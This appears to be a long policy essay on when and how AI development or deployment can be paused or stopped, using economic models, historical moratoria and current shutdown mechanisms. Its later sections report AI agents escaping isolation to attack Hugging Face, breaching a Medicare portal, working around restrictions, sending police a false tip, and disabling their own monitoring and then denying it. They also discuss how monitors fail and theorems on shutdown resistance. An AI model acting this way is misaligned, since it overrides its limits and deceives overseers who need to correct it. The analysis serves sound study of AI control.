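In the paper's numerical example, μ starts at 20 per cent and λ is 5 per cent a year. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8 per cent, and after 40 to about 3 per cent. A sector should switch when its immediate gain in output exceeds the expected loss from a disaster. That loss is proportional to μ × λ × η, where η is the probability that the sector cannot switch back.

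The best course is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster as confidence grows. If the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year, full adoption takes about 40 years when the new one improves by 2.6 per cent, and almost 60 when it improves by 3.8 per cent. A faster-improving technology calls for slower adoption because its potential for damage also grows faster, and because most of its benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay loses only a small part of them. This result holds only for harms that exceed the technology's benefits. For smaller harms, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

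In the model, η is the share of sectors using the technology that cannot switch back. The published example sets it at one half. If it were one tenth, the same formulas would give full adoption after about 22 years instead of 43 at the lower growth rate, and after about 34 instead of 59 at the higher one. Being able to switch back in more sectors therefore justifies much faster adoption, even if the disaster never happens and no sector ever has to switch.

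The direction of the effect deserves more weight than the numbers of years. The model covers how widely an economy uses a technology, not how quickly laboratories build more capable versions. It leaves out extinction, and Acemoglu and Lensman say that its inputs are hugely uncertain. They also find that private companies will adopt the technology too fast if they bear only part of the damage, so the companies' choices are a poor guide to the best speed.

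### Learning by use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the danger just by waiting. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and objects that many harms appear only when people use a technology. Laboratory tests can show whether a chatbot gives wrong answers, but they can't easily show how ten years of chatbot use affects students' motivation. If people can learn about harms only through use, delaying adoption also postpones the knowledge that was supposed to justify the delay.

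Gans's model has two periods, and wider use in the first makes people more likely to discover any harm before the second. Suppose, for illustration, that using AI everywhere brings a benefit of 1 per period but also does damage of 5 per period if it is harmful, and that the second period counts for 90 per cent as much as the first. Without learning, people should use it if the chance of harm is below 20 per cent. If they learn by using it and can withdraw it afterwards, they should use it everywhere if the chance is below about 32 per cent, because the information is worth the risk of a bad first period.

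If they can't withdraw the technology, they should use it everywhere only up to about 12 per cent. Between there and roughly 23 per cent, they should use it in part of the economy and watch what happens. The chance to learn should then make optimists more careful and moderate pessimists a little bolder.

Gans argues against a general delay, but in this model the ability to withdraw the technology raises the acceptable chance of harm for full use from 12 to 32 per cent. Gans disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman about how people learn, but in both models people can adopt a technology sooner if they can withdraw it.

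Learning about AI's dangers by using it works better for some dangers than for others. Gans is mainly concerned with misinformation, lost jobs and cyberattacks, and treats catastrophic risks as a separate concern about more general AI. With catastrophic risks, the first clear signal could be the catastrophe itself, when it would be too late for anyone to use the lesson. In a later paper, Gans finds that rules applied after the fact, especially legal liability, often work better than restrictions in advance, but a court can't compensate anyone after an existential catastrophe. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* suggests a middle course of small experiments, which would reveal harms while people can still limit them.

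### What a brake is worth

An illustrative example shows how much the ability to stop could add. Suppose that the next step in AI development is dangerous with probability p. It yields +100 if it is safe and −1,000 if it is dangerous, and not taking it yields 0. A "brake" in this example is the whole process of noticing a danger and halting in time. It stops 90 per cent of dangerous cases and also, by mistake, 10 per cent of safe ones. The expected values are:

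- without a brake, 100(1 − p) − 1,000p = 100 − 1,100p
- with the brake, 90(1 − p) − 100p = 90 − 190p
- with no brake but twice the benefit, 200(1 − p) − 1,000p = 200 − 1,200p

| Probability of danger | No brake | No brake, doubled benefit | Brake | Brake that fails half the time in real danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89 | 188 | 88 | 84 |
| 5% | 45 | 140 | 81 | 58 |
| 10% | −10 | 80 | 71 | 26 |
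| 20% | −120 | −40 | 52 | −38 |

The ability to stop is worth having once the probability of danger exceeds about 1.1 per cent. Above about 11 per cent, it is worth more than a doubling of the benefits. At 5 per cent, it adds about 36 points, even though it goes unused in 86 per cent of cases. Fire insurance similarly benefits a homeowner whether or not the house burns down.

Below 11 per cent, doubling the benefits is better, so the example doesn't show that control always matters more than progress. The thresholds depend on how bad the danger is. If a dangerous step caused a loss of 10,000 instead of 1,000, the brake would be worth having above 0.1 per cent and would be better than doubling the benefits above 1.2 per cent.

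To benefit from being able to stop, people also have to tell safe steps from dangerous ones. If they stopped half of each, they would do no better than tossing a coin to decide whether to proceed. The value of an off switch therefore depends partly on good tests, just as the forest planner's option is worth nothing without new information.

In the last column, the brake still stops 10 per cent of safe steps, but it fails half the time when people pull it in real danger, perhaps because the system resists or has already spread. At a 20 per cent probability of danger, the expected value is −38, so it would be better not to proceed, but people who trusted the brake would go ahead expecting +52.

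### Stopping distance

AI development continues between a warning and an effective halt, just as a car keeps moving while its driver notices a hazard and brakes. The capability gained in that time is the speed of progress multiplied by the reaction time, so the warning has to come while capability is still at least that far below the dangerous level.

The nonprofit METR measures the speed of progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long humans take to do software tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), frontier models' horizon doubled every four months in METR's original trend, and METR's November 2026 update found that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Doubling every four months is a speed of a quarter of a doubling per month, so a reaction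 time of six months allows one and a half doublings. The table shows how many times longer the horizon becomes during the reaction time at METR's original speed, half that speed, and twice that speed.

| Time from warning to effective halt | Doubling every 8 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.08 |
| One month | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Six months | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8 |
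| One year | 2.8 | 8 | 64 |

If AI progresses at METR's rate and a halt takes six months, the warning has to come when the time horizon is about a third of the dangerous length. Halving the reaction time helps as much as halving the speed of progress, so a faster halt and slower progress can partly replace each other. A technical stop that works in milliseconds, like the one Nvidia describes, shortens the delay very little if people need months to agree that the warning is real.

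The doubling time of METR's time horizons seems solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), it changes by less than 10 per cent under every variation of the analysis. The horizons are less certain, and one plausible error in the human task times would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At four months per doubling, that is nearly five months of progress, so an error in measuring models' current horizons could use up most of a six-month margin.

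A longer time horizon also doesn't necessarily mean more danger. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Progress is less impressive on tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

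Other evidence points to a longer stopping distance. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report for METR, finds that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure, which could delay warnings. Newsroom America mentions a November 2026 METR study that found AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. If recursive self-improvement goes further, progress will speed up during the reaction time, so multiplying today's speed by the delay will underestimate the stopping distance.

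### Brakes and steering

At Davos in January 2025, the Chinese vice premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car on an expressway, and said that a driver who isn't sure the brake works would not feel safe pressing the accelerator (Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai, *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation*, 2025). There is also a familiar saying that good brakes let a driver go faster.

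The ability to stop can justify moving faster. In the illustrative example, the next step is worth taking only if the probability of danger is below about 9 per cent without a brake, or 47 per cent with one. Similarly, a developer that halves its reaction time can go twice as fast and still stop within the same distance. Acemoglu and Lensman also note that faster adoption can become the best choice if rules prevent misuse.

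All of this depends on the brake working. If it fails half the time in real danger, the limit is only 14 per cent. Ding also said that China already had robust regulation and was confident of managing AI well. This statement of policy doesn't show that China, or any other country, could halt a dangerous project in time.

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, thinks being able to steer AI matters more than being able to brake it. In April 2026 he told a conference in Geneva that a car without brakes is in trouble on a hill, but "you're in even more trouble if there's no steering wheel". Okic reports in *Time to apply the brakes to runaway AI, says pioneer* that Hinton wants regulation to provide the steering.

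Hinton's point matters because a developer that halts needs a safer direction when it resumes. Gans warns that market pressure and scientists' incentives can concentrate research on very few designs, so that when harm appears, no workable alternative is ready. He cites nuclear power, where early choices made for military reasons shaped civilian reactors long afterwards. He wants governments to fund several approaches to AI, including some that companies neglect.

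Steering cannot replace brakes entirely, however. Developers who don't yet know which direction is safe may need to stop while they find out.

### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

Warnings about AI will be less clear than the obstacles drivers can usually see in the road, and false alarms do harm. At a 5 per cent probability of danger, the brake in the example stops being worth having if it halts more than about 47 per cent of safe steps. That threshold applies if every mistaken halt loses the benefit permanently. If development resumes after a few months, the loss is much smaller. But Carlsmith worries that badly calibrated restraint could cause a political backlash without making anyone safer, and then people might ignore the next alarm.

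People who feel protected may also take more risks. Some of this is reasonable, since a good brake is meant to make riskier steps worthwhile, but they may take more risk than the brake justifies. Suppose a developer without a brake would take a step with a 5 per cent probability of danger and an expected value of 45. With a brake that works as designed, the developer could accept a probability of up to 24 per cent before being worse off than before. If the brake fails half the time in real danger, that limit falls to 7 per cent, and a small increase in risk-taking would cancel the brake's whole benefit. How strongly AI developers would respond in this way is an open question.

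An executive or a president might hesitate to pause AI, because doing so could wipe out billions of dollars of investment or hand the lead to a rival, based on evidence that experts dispute. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes a similar problem in fisheries, where political pressure leads officials to resolve doubts in favour of catching more fish. An off switch that works perfectly in tests may be worth very little if the people in charge of it would not use it. In the example, at a 20 per cent probability of danger, going ahead is better than not starting only if leaders act on at least 70 per cent of alarms. Agreeing in advance on what triggers a halt could help, because nobody would then have to make the whole case during a crisis.

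Braking a car is also easy to reverse, while a ban on AI might not be. Agencies and treaties can outlast the reasons for them, and researchers and companies may move on to other work. Carlsmith fears that some international schemes for restraint would concentrate power over AI in a few hands, which might also be hard to undo. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that reversibility is a matter of degree, and that waiting can permanently close off an opportunity. People who die during a delay cannot benefit if development later resumes.

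Option value therefore counts against hard-to-reverse bans as well as hard-to-reverse launches. The OECD chapter makes the same point about climate change, where waiting to act avoids unrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming. Someone who expects the worst from superintelligence may still prefer a ban that is difficult to lift, because a future government might otherwise lift it too soon. But that preference depends on confidence about the danger, and option value doesn't support it.

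## What pauses and emergency stops did in other technologies

Governments, companies and scientists have stopped risky work before, in biology, weapons testing, aviation and finance. Some of these stops held until people had dealt with the danger, but others collapsed or made matters worse. These cases offer some evidence on whether people who can stop risky work will do so, and on what happens when they resume it.

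### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have spliced together from different organisms. In 1971, Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to put genes from SV40, a cancer-causing virus, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a biologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, warned that the altered bacteria might spread among people, and Berg paused the experiment. By the summer of 1973, other researchers had made gene splicing easy enough for many laboratories to attempt similar work. Scientists at a conference that year asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers, and the Academy asked Berg for help.

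In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment: giving bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They wrote that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the deferral might mean some worthwhile experiments never happened. They wanted it to last until researchers had tried to evaluate the hazards, and proposed an international meeting early in 1975 to discuss them.

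Nobody had the power to enforce this request, and nobody inspected laboratories. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that every laboratory complied, but without inspections that can only mean that no breach came to light.

The meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California, with about 150 scientists, some lawyers and 16 journalists. Most participants agreed to resume the research under strict rules. In July 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of such work, turned these rules into guidelines that matched precautions to the danger of each experiment. The lowest level of physical containment, P1, was ordinary laboratory practice, and the highest, P4, required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. For some experiments,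 scientists also had to use bacteria weakened so that only about one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. The NIH could withhold money from anyone who broke the rules.

*Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) reports that companies that took no NIH money followed the guidelines voluntarily. But commercial competition strained the rules. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) recounts that Stanford applied for a patent on gene splicing in November 1974, during the moratorium, on behalf of two scientists who had signed Berg's letter. In early 1977, a researcher in a San Francisco laboratory racing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. His colleagues discovered the breach on 4 February but kept studying the resulting clones before destroying them.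 The university investigated only after rumours spread.

The moratorium briefly delayed some research, but in return laboratories became safer, scientists gained public trust, and Congress passed no restrictive law. The moratorium probably didn't avert a disaster. Berg wrote in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004) that scientists had since carried out hundreds of millions of such experiments without any documented harm to public health. According to the magazine Distillations, James Watson, who had signed the letter, later dismissed the moratorium as "a silly emotional response".

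Asilomar is therefore good evidence that scientists can stop, but weak evidence that their precautions would have contained a real danger. In *The Asilomar Conference*, a 2015 study for MIRI, Grace notes that the weakened bacteria turned out to be hardier than their designers believed. Researchers also tended to think other people's experiments were risky but their own were safe. Grace finds it unclear whether they would have halted a large part of their field if it had looked more dangerous.

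The organisers of the Asilomar conference kept biological weapons off the agenda. *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (South Seattle Emerald, 2025) reports that the Soviet Union sent three respected scientists to the conference while planning secret weapons work with the technique under discussion. Voluntary restraint among scientists who published their work did not stop a state willing to hide its work.

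### Gain-of-function research, 2014 to 2017

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger property. The disputed experiments make dangerous viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease, so that scientists can learn how a pandemic might start. Experiments with H5N1 bird flu caused alarm in 2011 and 2012, and safety lapses at American government laboratories added to that alarm in 2014. On 17 October 2014 the White House paused federal funding for work that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air.

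The Congressional Research Service's *Global Pandemics* (2025) counts 18 projects affected by the pause, of which 7 later received exemptions. Francis Collins, who headed the NIH at the time, said 21 projects were affected and 10 received exemptions, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*. By either count, 11 projects stayed on hold. Officials could check compliance through grant records, but the pause did not cover research funded by other governments or private donors.

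The pause ended in December 2017, when the US health department adopted a procedure for reviewing such projects before funding them. The procedure had taken three years to write. The department's reviewers then considered only four projects, according to ASPR's *Research Reviews*, a page from the department's preparedness office. Two of them had received money before the pause, and the scientists then spent that money on other research under the same grants.

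Nobody knows whether the pause prevented an outbreak, and people still dispute its scope. The NIH funded a study of bat coronaviruses that involved the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Some critics argue that the pause should have covered this study, but the NIH concluded that it did not meet the criteria.

A broader version of the pause is now in force. In 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend "dangerous" gain-of-function research, and a 2026 policy bars federal money for seven kinds of it. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), 40 projects that stopped in 2025 remain on hold. About half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, said the policy could be too loose or too strict because its wording is so uncertain. A pause on "dangerous" AI training would have the same problem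 unless policymakers defined the term precisely. A limit on the size of training runs would be clearer, but it could still catch harmless models and miss small, dangerous ones.

### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1961

In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to suspend nuclear tests while the great powers negotiated a permanent ban, and the Soviet Union accepted within a week. In the seven weeks before the American moratorium began on 31 October, the United States set off a series of explosions in Nevada to complete as much of its testing programme as it could. AI companies might react similarly to an announced pause by starting their largest training runs early.

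The moratorium rested on statements by the two governments, with no treaty or inspectors. Other countries could detect large atmospheric explosions from far away, but small underground ones were much harder to identify. The Soviet Union would accept only a ban without verification, while the United States and Britain insisted on intrusive checks, according to ADST's *Negotiating the Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016). Bowdoin College's *Beneath the Surface* (2023) attributes the Soviet position to a fear that inspectors would discover how much Moscow had exaggerated its arsenal.

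Pressure to resume nuclear testing grew on both sides. In Washington, supporters of small battlefield weapons wanted to test them (Burr and Montford, 2003). By July 1961 Americans favoured testing by two to one, according to a Gallup poll cited in the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. At the end of August the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing. It carried out 31 tests in three months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history, of at least 50 megatons. President Kennedy said the Soviets had acted "without warning but after a great deal of preparation". The United States tested a weapon underground on 15 September 1961 and resumed atmospheric tests the following April.

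The moratorium gave the world nearly three years without fallout from new American or Soviet tests. But the Soviet Union secretly spent part of that time preparing to resume testing, and then carried out much of its delayed testing in a burst. Public fear of the new fallout helped push governments towards the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, according to the Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty*. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space, but not underground. The negotiators solved the verification problem by banning only tests that could be detected from a distance.

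### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 to 2020

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Faulty flight-control software called MCAS contributed to both crashes. The 737 MAX stayed in service after the first crash. Regulators around the world grounded it within days of the second, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued its order on 13 March.

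Compliance was easy to check. Every airliner is on a national register and appears on radar and in public timetables, so an airline couldn't have secretly carried passengers on a MAX. Airlines also had other aircraft to fly, though not always enough.

The grounding lasted 20 months, until the FAA lifted it on 18 November 2020. The FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) required operators to fix each existing aircraft, carry out maintenance and train their pilots before flying passengers again. The order could be this specific because investigators had worked out what had gone wrong.

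The crashes and the grounding cost Boeing about $20 billion, according to Reuters' *U.S. lifts Boeing 737 MAX flight ban after crash probes*. Relatives of the victims condemned the decision to let the aircraft fly. They and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader objected to the FAA's review and alleged that the agency was too close to Boeing, according to Flying's *FAA Approves 737 Max Service*. Their complaint is relevant to AI because a regulator that depends on a company's engineers to understand its product may struggle to judge when that product is safe.

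### Stock-market circuit breakers

A circuit breaker halts trading automatically when prices fall too far, to give investors time to think. American exchanges introduced market-wide breakers in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. Under the rules in force in 2020, trading stopped for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index fell 7 per cent from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reached 13 per cent. At 20 per cent, trading stopped for the rest of the day. The 7 and 13 per cent halts could each happen only once a day, according to the SEC, the American markets regulator.

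The circuit breaker stopped trading on four days in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread. The exchange operator NYSE says its market performed as designed. A study by the World Federation of Exchanges found that returns became steadier and selling pressure eased after the halts, according to DerivSource. Both assessments come from the industry that runs the halts. Prices might also have steadied without the halts, since panics often pass, and we can't compare those days with the same days without a breaker.

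China's experience was very different. Its circuit breaker, which took effect at the start of 2016, stopped trading for 15 minutes when an index of large companies moved 5 per cent, and for the rest of the day at 7 per cent. On 4 January, the first trading day, shares fell 5 per cent by the early afternoon. When trading resumed, they quickly fell to the 7 per cent limit and the market closed (CFA Institute, *China's Circuit Breaker*, 2016). Three days later the market closed half an hour after opening, and that evening the regulator suspended the breaker.

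Investors probably rushed to sell before the next halt could trap them, which economists call the magnet effect. In China, the thresholds for a short halt and for ending the day's trading were only two percentage points apart, compared with 13 in the United States. The regulator said that the breaker's "negative effect outweighed its positive effect" but denied that it was the main cause of the slump, according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016). However, an analysis of trading within each day found no magnet effect, so the breaker's bad reputation may be partly due to its starting in a week when prices were falling anyway.

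An automatic trigger is attractive for AI mainly because it doesn't depend on a leader's courage, but everyone knows in advance what will set it off. If a pause would begin once any company's model reached a certain score on a dangerous-capability test, companies would have a reason to train models that stay just below that score, or to rush other projects through before a rival reached it.

### Nuclear power after Fukushima

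After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Germany shut down more than half of its nuclear capacity. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, used hourly data from power plants to estimate what would have happened otherwise. They found that coal power and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power, and that the change cost society about $12 billion a year. More than 70 per cent of that cost came from roughly 1,100 deaths a year from air pollution. The published version, Jarvis and colleagues (2022), gives a lower range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, but deaths still account for most of it. The paper concludes that the closures would seem worthwhile only to someone who greatly overestimated the risk or cost of a nuclear accident.

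These figures depend on how many deaths the researchers attribute to a given amount of soot and on the value they assign to each death. The working paper's numbers imply nearly $8 million per death. A defender of the phase-out could reply that coal was at fault, and that a government could have closed its coal plants first. That order would make the policy look better in principle, but it would not change the number of deaths from the policy Germany chose.

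Japan stopped all its reactors after the Fukushima accident. Electricity became more expensive, people used less heating, and more of them died in very cold weather. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, concluded that the shutdown had contributed to more deaths than the accident. This claim is less secure than the German estimate. In a research brief by Neidell and colleagues, the accident's toll is 1,232 deaths from the evacuation, which was itself a precaution, and a projected 130 from radiation. Deaths from higher prices exceed that total within four years only if the researchers' results hold for the whole country. The abstract of a later version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (2021), still reports the finding about cold weather but no longer compares the deaths with the accident's toll.

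Germany and Japan shut down nuclear plants that people already relied on. A pause in training new AI models would leave the existing ones running, so the main loss would be the benefits that better models would have brought. Switching off AI systems that hospitals or power grids had come to depend on would be closer to what Germany and Japan did.

### What separated the stops that held

These cases cannot provide a success rate for pauses, because they are famous ones and nobody has a complete list from which to draw a fair sample. Success is also hard to define when the danger may never have existed, as with recombinant DNA. Grace treats Asilomar as a single data point, valuable mainly because there are so few others. Still, five conditions help explain why some stops held better than others.

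| Stop | Few actors | Visible activity | Substitute | Condition for restarting | Authority to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Yes | Partly | Other experiments | Review of the hazards | None at first, then the NIH through funding |
| Gain-of-function | Yes | Yes, in grant records | Other research | A review procedure | White House, over federal money only |
| Nuclear tests | Yes | Only above ground | None | None | None over both states |
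| 737 MAX | Yes | Yes | Other aircraft | Specified repairs and training | Aviation regulators |
| US market halts | Few exchanges, many traders | Yes | Trading later | A fixed time | Exchanges and regulator |
| China's market halts | Few exchanges, many traders | Yes | Trading later | A fixed time | Exchanges and regulator |

The two market rows are the same, yet China abandoned its circuit breaker within a week. A mechanism can therefore meet these conditions and still fail if its trigger is badly designed. The test moratorium had only two main parties and still did not last, so having few parties is not enough on its own.

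The condition that there be **few actors** holds fairly well for frontier AI, since only a handful of companies train the most capable models. In 2015 Grace thought AI compared poorly with recombinant DNA because AI researchers rarely led safety efforts and the feared harms were many years away. Both differences have shrunk, now that four heads of AI companies have endorsed pacing. Money remains a large difference, because gene splicing had hardly any commercial value in 1974, whereas AI companies have huge investments to protect. Berg doubted that the Asilomar model could settle disputes involving strong economic interests, and the insulin race suggests he was right to worry.

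AI development is hard to observe from outside, which makes it more like underground nuclear testing than aviation. Large data centres are easy to find, but an outsider can't easily tell whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Tracking the chips could help, but would reveal little about research into better algorithms, which may need far less hardware. If negotiators followed the 1963 nuclear test ban treaty, they would begin with the largest training runs and accept that some dangerous work would continue out of sight.

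Companies that stopped training larger models would have other work to turn to, as virologists did when they moved their grant money to other projects. They could still sell their existing models, study them and make them safer, which would make a pause easier for them. This other work would do little for patients waiting for a cure that only a more capable system could find, and Bostrom's case for speed is based on those patients.

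**A condition for restarting.** AI falls furthest short here. The FAA could list the repairs an aircraft needed, but nobody can yet write such a list for a superintelligence. MIRI would end a halt once researchers know how to build such systems safely, but that condition doesn't include a test for whether they do. The Asilomar scientists also had little data, so they agreed to meet on a fixed date, look at the evidence and decide. An AI pause could end the same way, with a scheduled decision on whether to go ahead under stated safeguards. However, the people deciding might have too much at stake in resuming, as critics said of both Asilomar and the FAA.

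A pause needs someone with the authority to enforce it. American officials controlled gene splicing and gain-of-function research largely through grants. Grants give officials little control over companies that raise their own money, so a government would need legal power over them, like the FAA's power over airlines. No one has such power over rival states. An international AI pause without inspections would resemble the test moratorium, and each side would have reason to suspect the other of preparing to break it.

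The timing of these stops is less encouraging. Regulators grounded the MAX only after a second crash, and American exchanges adopted circuit breakers only after the 1987 collapse. An existential catastrophe would allow no second chance. Recombinant DNA is the one case here in which people stopped before any harm occurred. Laboratory accidents that fell far short of an outbreak persuaded the White House to begin the gain-of-function pause. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in 2026 was a similar warning. It alarmed people in the industry but was small enough to leave them time to respond.

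## Whether a running AI system can be stopped and corrected

To stop a running AI system, people have to notice that something is wrong, decide to act, and send an order that takes effect. Afterwards they have to undo the damage and correct whatever caused it. If one step fails, completing the others may not help.

Suppose that a company notices half of all dangerous behaviour in time and makes the right decision in 90 per cent of those cases. Suppose also that 99 per cent of its orders go out and 99 per cent of those work. It would then stop 44 per cent of the dangerous behaviour. Making the last two steps perfect would raise this only to 45 per cent, but noticing 80 per cent of the behaviour would raise it to 71 per cent. These figures are made up, and the calculation is valid only if each step fails independently, which might not be true of a system that was trying to avoid a stop, because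 it could interfere with several steps at once.

### Noticing and deciding

AI companies use other AI models to watch their agents. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a test of Anthropic's monitors on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials of each. The monitors caught 8 attacks in all ten trials and 20 in none. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so the monitors may catch ordinary misbehaviour more often.

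OpenAI's monitors read an agent's chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it acts, and alert staff when something looks dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. This monitoring needs about 20 per cent more compute, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has acknowledged that a model's written reasoning does not always show its real motives.

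Several incidents in 2026 went unnoticed at first. The attack on Hugging Face started during internal tests of hacking ability, for which OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards. OpenAI reports in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of its own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI says its present monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it made that judgement in hindsight, when it already knew what to look for.

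In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, November 2026). *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In July, one Claude model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting this "unacceptable".

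OpenAI also described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. Whatever the cause, weaker monitoring makes every later step in stopping and correcting an agent less likely.

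In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer writes that relying on people to shut down an AI system works only if they can judge when to do so and then act on that judgement. He doubts both, since the system may be hard to assess and its owners may want to keep its benefits.

### Making the order take effect

In November 2026 OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping the models in its research programme. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), when a monitor or a member of staff decides to stop a job, Control Room marks it as terminated. The next time the job requests to use the model, the software that runs the model checks for permission and blocks the request. This can take up to 35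 seconds because the software stores recent permissions for a short time. OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay.

If Control Room breaks down, or someone turns it off or tampers with it, all the jobs under it lose permission to run until it is working again. Because of this design, which engineers call "failing closed", an agent could not keep itself running by disabling Control Room. The system covers all of OpenAI's research on frontier models, but the models OpenAI sells to the public have separate arrangements.

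Salesforce sells a similar tool for businesses. Its Agent Kill Switch can halt a single request, an agent or a whole company account, and it blocks the credentials an agent needs to work. Neither tool relies on the agent's cooperation.

At OpenAI, deciding whether to stop an agent now takes longer than stopping it. A monitor can automatically pause the agent in the most serious cases. But when staff have to investigate, they may take 30 minutes, about fifty times as long as the technical halt, and an agent can do a great deal in that time.

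Stopping a model also does not undo what it has done. Staff can restore a deleted file from a backup, but they cannot recall stolen data after someone publishes it. For this reason, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses irreversible threats separately from reversible ones. Staff must stop an irreversible act before it happens, so companies also try to limit what an agent can reach. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*.

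### Why a system might avoid a shutdown

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a machine whose only objective is to fetch coffee. Even without a fear of death, the machine could resist a shutdown if it worked out that it can't fetch the coffee when it is off. The same is true of almost any other objective. Conitzer points out that this undermines the plan of waiting until a system looks dangerously capable and then shutting it down, because by then the system may be able to prevent the shutdown.

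Researchers call a system "corrigible" if it accepts correction, which involves more than accepting a shutdown. In a 2015 definition by Nate Soares and colleagues, a corrigible system tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes.

Some researchers have tried to prove that AI systems are likely to resist being shut down. A 2024 theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley concerns an agent that can influence the chance that someone presses its shutdown button. If the agent satisfies some standard conditions of rational choice and prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, it will reliably try to stop anyone from pressing it. Most agents with work to do would have that preference.

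Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects to the theorem's assumption that the agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with the shutdown button, apart from the consequences. An agent that cares about human wishes would distinguish between continuing when nobody objects and continuing after someone has asked it to stop. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. An urgent request to stop is also evidence, and should make the system think it more likely that continuing would be disastrous.

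Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) prove a different result, about situations that a system did not encounter in training. For any set of goals that favours shutdown in such a situation, they construct other sets that fit the training equally well and favour staying on. If all these sets are equally likely to result from training, and there are many ways of staying on, the system will probably avoid shutdown. Thorstad replies that the sets are not equally likely. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably not steal an albino snake, even if it has never encountered one.

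Thorstad shows that the theorems do not establish that dangerous systems would resist being shut down. However, the replies depend on training having made a system care about human wishes, including in situations unlike those it was trained on. Experiments are needed to find out whether training has done this.

### The off-switch game

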